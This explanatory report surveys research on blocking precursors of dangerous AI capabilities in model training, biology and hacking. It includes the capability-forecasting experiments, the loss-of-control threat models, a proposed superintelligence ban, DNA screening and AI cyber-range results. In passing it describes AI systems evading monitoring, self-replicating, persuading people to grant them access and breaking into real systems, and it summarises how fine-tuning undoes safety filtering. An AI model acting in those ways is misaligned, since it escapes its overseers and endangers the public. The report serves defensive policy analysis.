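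These objections don't all count equally against blocking. If the dangerous capability doesn't need the precursor, blocking the precursor fails, however early the defender starts. Bad timing is a problem mainly for defenders who wait for the precursor to appear before they act. If a developer has kept a necessary skill out of the model from the start, it doesn't matter that the dangerous capability would otherwise have appeared at the same time. A third factor that causes both capabilities is a worse problem than bad timing, because a defender might suppress the precursor and leave that cause untouched.

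Barnett and Thiergart concluded that regulators should require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and should halt development if they can't. A defender who assumes that a dangerous capability depends on a simpler one should have to justify that assumption too. The most direct evidence would come from experiments on models during training.

### Experiments on small models

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, a capability whose mechanism researchers already knew a good deal about. Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later has "Mrs" again, a model with induction will predict "Dalloway".

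Induction in a language model means finding what followed a word, such as "Mrs", the last time it appeared. Models do this with attention heads, components that use information from earlier words. One head, called a previous-token head, records which word came just before each word. A second head, in a later layer, uses those records to find what followed "Mrs". Earlier research found that the previous-token head forms before induction appears.

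Howe trained 45 very small models on an artificial language. Thirty had the same design and settings and differed only in their random starting point. Howe made it impossible for the other fifteen to learn induction. Ten of these trained on text with no repetition, which gave them no examples to learn it from, and five had only one layer, while induction needs a second head in a later layer.

All thirty ordinary models learned induction, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training time, and models in which it formed sooner also learned induction sooner. A model's overall error during training predicted the order in which models learned induction equally well, but gave only about 50 steps of warning. There were no false alarms among the fifteen blocked models.

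Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on new models. It predicted the right interval for all ten models with a wider design and for nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language.

#### Whether induction needs the early sign

These results show that the previous-token head reliably forms before induction, but they don't directly show that induction requires it, because Howe blocked induction rather than the head. The head also never formed in the ten models trained without repetition. Howe had expected it to form anyway, but in that language it was useful only when text repeated. Both the head and induction therefore depended on a third factor, repetition, which is the problem Barnett and Thiergart warned about. A direct test would suppress the previous-token head in otherwise ordinary models and check whether they learned induction another way.

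The first head is probably necessary for this mechanism, since the second head uses what the first one records. But the same behaviour can have more than one mechanism. Howe's first version of the artificial language let models predict repeated text from its position, without induction, and Howe had to redesign the language to prevent this. If a two-layer model can learn a second way to predict repeated text, a much larger model can probably learn more.

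The sign can also appear without the capability. Howe built a "trap" language in which knowing the previous word helped with the basic task, and again made induction impossible in ten models. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so the original rule gave ten false alarms. Howe eliminated them by also requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the model's behaviour on repeated text. The head could still be necessary for induction without being sufficient, but a regulator who treated it as proof of the capability would have been wrong about all ten models.

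The paper also shows a precursor to grokking that clearly wasn't a prerequisite for it. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. In ordinary runs on images of handwritten digits, the overall size of the model's weights gave good advance warning of this change. Howe then looked at runs in which the weights had been held at a size where ordinary models never learned the rule. These models learned it anyway, and the median warning time fell to zero.

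#### How long the warning lasts

The 975 steps turned out not to be a constant. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. The proportion was steadier. Across 80 runs, the sign appeared at a median of 84.3% of the time it took the capability to emerge, which gives:

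time of capability ≈ 1.19 × time of sign

If the sign appears at step 5,000, the capability should follow around step 5,950. Howe tested a version of this rule on five new models, and it held for all five.

Nobody knows whether the proportion holds for large models or for other capabilities. If it does, the sign of a dangerous capability that emerged on day 60 of a training run would appear on about day 51, or anywhere from day 44 to day 54 given the range across the 80 runs. A developer who tested the model once a fortnight could easily miss the sign before the capability emerged.

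Howe found the same order in three families of openly published models, including OLMo-2. After OLMo-2 had trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the previous-token head had formed but induction had not. Induction had appeared by the next version Howe checked, at 21 billion tokens. These are real language models, but small by current standards, and the public versions are too far apart in training to measure the gap between the two steps precisely.

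The experiments are unusually careful, and Howe ran them on a single consumer graphics card. However, they cover only one capability, induction. Howe acknowledges that it was a convenient choice because it has a known antecedent and "most capabilities of concern do not". Companies also train only one copy of each leading model, so they have no versions with a capability blocked to compare it with. Howe suggests that they create such versions by removing the training material that the capability needs.

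#### Skills that help without being needed

Skill-It, a method that Mayee Chen and colleagues published in 2023, uses a map of how a model's skills relate to choose what to train it on next. The map has an arrow from skill A to skill B if the model needs less data to learn B when it also trains on A. For example, English grammar exercises might help a model learn to write questions in English, so it would make sense to include them in the training data.

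This is useful for training, but such an arrow from A to B means only that A helps the model learn B. The model may still learn B from examples of B alone, given more data. Blocking A would then make B harder to learn and perhaps delay it, which would be of some use to a defender, but it would not prevent B.

When a skill appears can also depend more on the training set-up than on other skills. Howe cites Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox (2025), who used a few settings, such as how much text a model processes at once, and simple statistics of that text to predict when induction would form. Five of the model series Howe examined shared such settings, and induction appeared in all of them at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens into training.

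### No agreed list for loss of control

Induction is simple enough that researchers can diagram its parts. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is much harder to break down. In their November 2025 report, Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause it, which smaller capabilities make those up, or what level of each would be dangerous.

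Large groups of experts helped to write both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Both documents mention deception, self-replication, AI research and situational awareness. The safety report adds persuasion, hacking and the ability to model what others are thinking, while the EU code adds several items that are behaviours rather than capabilities, such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about whether self-replication is strictly necessary for the risks from "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which AI systems spread and adapt by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* didn't settle what combination of capabilities loss of control would take, and experts still disagree about it.

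Stix and Pistillo helped write the November 2025 report less than a year after they had proposed a list of indispensable capabilities. The group wrote that an approach based on capabilities would be "intuitive and ideal" but that policymakers couldn't yet act on it. They recommended limiting where companies use an AI system and what affordances and permissions it has there.

Resources and access are prerequisites too, and they are much easier to identify because a system clearly can't use what it can't reach, however skills develop. Defenders therefore often know which capabilities depend on particular resources or access, but they usually don't know which skills depend on others. Withholding access has a weakness, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge: a capable system might persuade someone to grant it.

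Newer measurements haven't established the order in which AI capabilities depend on one another. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes tests that scored AI systems on harmful motives, harmful capabilities and evading monitoring. Two models, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, had similar overall scores but very different combinations of the three. Among the most advanced models, general capability alone didn't explain the ranking. This is mild evidence against the idea that all dangerous traits increase together with one underlying factor, but the scores mix what a model can do with what it tends to do.

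*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed existing tests and judged the evidence for the relevant capabilities weak. It attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against concluding that the risk is low. Similarly, the lack of a proven order of dependence between capabilities doesn't show that no order exists.

### A bill that bans precursors

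US lawmakers have already tried to write precursors into law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

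Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill covers both superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

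"Could lead to superintelligence" is a much looser test than "is necessary for superintelligence", and many ordinary abilities meet it, including programming and mathematics. A list of true prerequisites could be shorter, since blocking any one of them would be enough to prevent superintelligence. Banning six traits makes more sense if nobody knows which of them matter, but each added trait brings more AI systems under the ban.

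Neither automating research nor hacking is clearly a prerequisite for superintelligence. AI that automates research might be the fastest way to build a superintelligence, but human researchers could conceivably get there more slowly without it. Hacking might help a superintelligence escape or do harm, but building one doesn't seem to require it.

The bill's prohibitions are also broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that when the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. Whether current systems "greatly accelerate" research is debatable. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had earlier, mostly because of AI's use in research. But the bill covers a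 system that automates research even if it doesn't accelerate that research.

The summary has a similar problem with hacking. It proposes that the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". But a model needs the same skills to break into a company's network whether or not the company has given permission, so removing those skills would also prevent lawful uses such as testing the company's defences.

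Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to be broad. Sanders told Cappelletti that he wanted to slow AI down, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Someone who thinks current development is too dangerous may be happy to stop ordinary AI research too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, takes a position in between in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Still, the main attraction of blocking a prerequisite is that it could stop the dangerous capability and leave most of the useful ones alone, and a ban this broad gives up that advantage.

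Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican votes in the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A narrower law would have to distinguish an AI system that builds its own successor from a coding assistant that helps an engineer build one. Both need largely the same skills, so the definition might have to depend on what the system is allowed to do, such as starting a large training run without a person's approval.

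## Biology: removing knowledge and controlling materials

To make a biological weapon, someone has to know what to make and how, obtain the materials, and carry out the laboratory work. All three are necessary, so blocking any one of them would be enough to prevent the weapon from being made. But each requirement can be met in more than one way. For example, an attacker could learn from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model.

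GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds that technical barriers currently make a successful attack by a lone attacker very unlikely. Future AI could erode these barriers by helping to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, teaching the specialised skills needed to make such a virus, or coaching the attacker through the operation. States are very different because they can employ people who already have the knowledge and skill.

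### Knowledge

Specialist knowledge is necessary, but it doesn't have to come from an AI model. Much of it is in published papers, and trained biologists already know a good deal of it. Taking it out of a model therefore removes only one source. The removal matters most for people who couldn't find or understand the right papers without help.

Developers can remove knowledge from a model in two ways: filtering the training data so the model never learns it, or unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget it. Unlearning takes less compute because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it tends to be shallow. Earlier research found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Attackers who have the weights can remove the wrapper, often with a few hundred steps of training or fewer.

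O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training text removes knowledge more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strict version removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 9.4% of the total, depending on the stage of training. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage and restored the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number of documents removed at that stage. This review took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

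The researchers measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

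On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they knew less than the unfiltered model but did slightly worse than models treated with "circuit breaking", a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

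#### Retraining and open books

A larger difference appeared when the researchers attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company could undo it by accident while adapting a model to its own business. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

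Ten thousand steps is not a lot, however. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training data. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the biology test and similar datasets, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise. An attacker with that expertise would need the model less, but one capable group could build the dataset, retrain the model and publish it for everyone else.

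Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each one. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

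O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because an attacker who can find the right paper could simply read it. That is partly true, but a beginner may find a paper and be unable to follow it, and explaining difficult papers is one of the things language models do best. Companies that keep their weights private could make use of the same weakness by connecting the missing material to the model for verified researchers and withholding it from everyone else.

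The team also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents how biologists write.

#### Results from a commercial developer

Anthropic tried filtering on its own models and reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reported. Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model knew little to begin with,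 so the experiment shows only roughly how filtering would affect a model that knew a lot. Chen and colleagues also left the effects of retraining to later work.

One of their results shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. They compared several classifiers, programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless. The one that did best on artificial examples needed too much compute to run on every document, so they used it to double-check what a lighter classifier had flagged. The resulting model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered documents, probably because the artificial examples were too different from real documents.

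Both experiments used models far weaker than today's leading ones. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the general biology it has read, but neither experiment tested this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described the evidence for filtering as early and said it was unclear how targeted and effective the method could be in practice. Some of the institute's researchers had worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

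Outsiders know little about what filtering the large companies do. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it published in 2025. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says of the companies' filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

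Filtering alone can't block the knowledge link, mainly because it doesn't cover every model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute, openly published models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. If even one open developer doesn't filter, the others may have gained only that much time.

### Materials

An attacker also needs physical material. Nuclear weapons require rare materials that governments guard, but many disease-causing organisms occur in nature. Synthetic DNA is the part of the supply chain that defenders can most easily watch. A customer sends a company a sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. They also check who the customer is, and staff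 look into anything suspicious before the order ships.

This is a form of hardening, so it works whichever AI model the customer used. It also causes legitimate users very little inconvenience, because few of them order anything that would be flagged.

#### What the software missed

AI can also help design new proteins, and this created a gap in the screening. Screening relies largely on resemblance to known sequences, and proteins redesigned with AI could look quite different. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins that are already a concern, then checked whether the companies' screening software would flag them. They describe DNA synthesis as "a choke point" for AI-assisted protein engineering, since a design is only a file until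 somebody makes it.

The team generated more than 75,000 variants, and thousands of them got past the biosecurity software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to still work like the original protein. The updated software still missed a small fraction of the variants.

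The number of misses probably overstates the danger, because changing a protein's sequence often stops it from working, and a protein that doesn't work is harmless even if it passes screening. The fix also reached the companies before the paper was published. But it dealt with redesigned versions of proteins that were already on a list. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly predicts that list-based screening will miss more AI-generated designs over time.

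Screening also has simpler gaps. CSIS describes it as uneven across the industry, and an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen orders. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no supplier checks the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to vet their customers. Someone who obtains a natural sample of an organism doesn't have to order its DNA.

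#### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a later executive order made it a condition of federal research funding. Under the resulting framework of April 2024, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that met its screening requirements. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than a year later, Legis1 (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether they had done so.

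A new U.S. policy on DNA screening had appeared by late November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it workable but points out that it covers only federally funded science. It doesn't cover private companies or people paying with their own money, and the people a defender worries about most are unlikely to have a federal grant.

Only Congress can close that gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier with American customers to screen. The bill would also have the screening tested through deliberate attempts to get past it. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening.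 The bill had not become law as of early December.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes biosecurity rules for suppliers of synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses the EU's efforts alongside those of the UK and New Zealand. She argues that an American requirement could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. The requirement would not reach suppliers that don't sell to the United States.

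### Laboratory skill

Someone with the right instructions and materials still has to do the laboratory work, and in biology that work is easy to get wrong. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. If AI can't teach this knowledge, the need for laboratory skill will remain a safeguard even when the controls on instructions and materials fail. Researchers have tested whether AI can teach it by running "uplift" trials, which compare people who have AI with people who don't.

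AI helps non-experts a great deal with writing laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute study mentioned earlier, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds aren't the same as probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

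The institute scored protocols from 1 to 10, and anything below 5 lacked at least one essential part. It also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scores. But the 4.7 figure covers only writing instructions, and a person who can write feasible instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

#### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier. The participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

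For eight weeks, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They had received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them any laboratory techniques. They had to work out how to measure tiny amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

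The main outcome showed no sign that AI helped. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The less demanding measures slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

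That range includes both a modest harm and a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter to a defender.

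The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues simplified the DNA task and provided a laboratory with the materials and equipment already in place. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

#### Skill or bad advice

A reanalysis published in November 2026 casts doubt on the obvious explanation that people failed because they lacked the manual skill to follow the AI's instructions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues) examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a selection, which they could do entirely on a computer.

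In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right pieces finished the task (21%), so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41%, about twice the earlier figure.

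So part of the apparent lack of skill was a lack of correct knowledge. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Still, a defender can't rely on lack of skill as a barrier if better advice would remove half of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show a larger benefit.

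The other trials fit this picture.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Wrote instructions for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | 57 novices | Answered questions and did biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
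| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) | 10 people | Followed a safe laboratory procedure | A slight advantage, in a trial too small to confirm it |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | No significant difference in completing the central tasks |

Results on paper have also changed quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit from AI, while a later one found that Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. The trials used different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the benefit has probably grown as the models have improved.

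#### Newer models and automated laboratories

No published trial of late-2026 models is yet as large as Hong and colleagues'. Developers still rely mostly on written exercises. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Experts marked the plans against 14 requirements. Reflection acknowledges that this exercise doesn't test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and it has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

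There is some evidence that AI can already help people with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. From mid-2025, models also beat experts when the question included a photograph, which is how a beginner would probably ask for help. In the institute's internal studies, novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used AI and how well they did. The institute's result doesn't show that AI caused the success, because the people who used it more may have been more determined.

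Professional scientists seem to find AI less useful in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In November, OpenAI released a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because earlier tests left out the failures, unclear images and conflicting results that real experiments produce. Attackers also have to repeat physical experiments, which slows them down however good the advice is.

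Automated laboratories could weaken the skill barrier more than better advice does. If a robot can carry out the procedure, the user doesn't need steady hands or years of practice. Legis1 reports that AI can already run some laboratory experiments with little human oversight. But most people would have to rent time on such equipment, so automation would also add a point where the company that owns it could check customers and their experiments, much as DNA suppliers do, and refuse an order. That protection would disappear if the equipment became cheap enough to own.

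### Which link to block

Laboratory work is the only one of the three links that every route requires in much the same form, because a person or machine must handle the material. It is also the hardest to block on purpose. Nobody can take back a skill once a person has learned it, and an attacker who lacks the skill can look for a partner who has it. Defenders benefit from the difficulty of laboratory work, but they don't control it, and AI is probably reducing it.

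Not every route requires buying synthetic DNA, but defenders can control this step. For a beginner who depends on an AI model and has no laboratory contacts, it is the closest thing to an unavoidable step, because they are unlikely to own a DNA synthesizer or know how to find and handle a natural sample. Screening orders would stop them whichever model they used, but only if every supplier did it, which the law doesn't currently require.

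Filtering is a weaker block because one unfiltered model is enough to get around it. But it's cheap and may keep some beginners from getting as far as placing an order. It adds less protection than an independent barrier would, because screening and lack of skill would also stop most of the people it stops.

These measures would do little to stop a state. A government can train its own scientists, make its own DNA and keep its own collection of organisms, so it doesn't need a chatbot's help or a supplier's permission. Blocking a state weapons programme would require other means, such as inspections and diplomacy.

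The hardest case to judge is someone in between, such as a biology graduate with access to a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. They also already have some of the skill that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. Filtering would remove only part of what they need to know, and screening may be the only remaining barrier that anyone can deliberately strengthen. The large laboratory trial admitted only novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help people with this training.

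## Hacking: securing software before AI can exploit it

Hackers often get into a computer through a flaw in its software. An AI that can find such flaws could exploit them to copy itself onto other people's machines, steal the weights of another model, or shut down a power station. If all three require a software flaw, removing the flaws would block all three.

Leading models already have this lower-tier capability, so developers can no longer stop it from appearing. They could try to remove it from future models, but defenders need it to find flaws in their own systems. Much of the work therefore goes into hardening, which here means fixing software before an attacker can exploit it.

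### How good AI has become at hacking

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. By May its tests were too easy, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved all six on every attempt.

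The institute also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending these networks, and the models started with access to them.

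In December, two newer OpenAI models solved a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

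The result has limits because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, the models found ways in that the network's builders hadn't put there. A company checking its own network will probably miss some too, so it can't be sure its list of routes is complete.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress changes the risks for every organisation. It advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

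AI has also broken into real systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Fixing the flaws they used could block that route, but the models would still be able to find other flaws.

### Finding the flaws first

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it, check that it's real, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix, and install it on every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster.

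In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, giving companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the project with another programme for security professionals and divided access into three tiers.

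According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows what a well-organised company can do with such a tool. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser.

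Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on this software, and volunteers often maintain it. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's project update and from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

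| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6%. But the number waiting for a fix tripled, because reports arrived faster than fixes. Only a small fraction of the flaws the models had found were reported.

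The speed at which people can check and fix flaws limits how quickly software gets secured. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, and Anthropic describes this human checking as the step that limits how many it can report. It sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without the independent check, so some of those may not be real flaws. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they can't write fixes quickly enough. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out the many flaws still unfixed.

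Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Neither figure is directly comparable with the open-source one, because the definition of an issue may differ.

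#### How much the project achieved

Anthropic sells the models it is describing, and outsiders have questioned its numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that the company had released too little detail for others to judge its claims.

Some of the flaws were also less serious than the model's ratings suggested. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. By May, Anthropic and the outside firms it hired had checked 1,752 supposedly serious flaws and confirmed 62.4% as serious.

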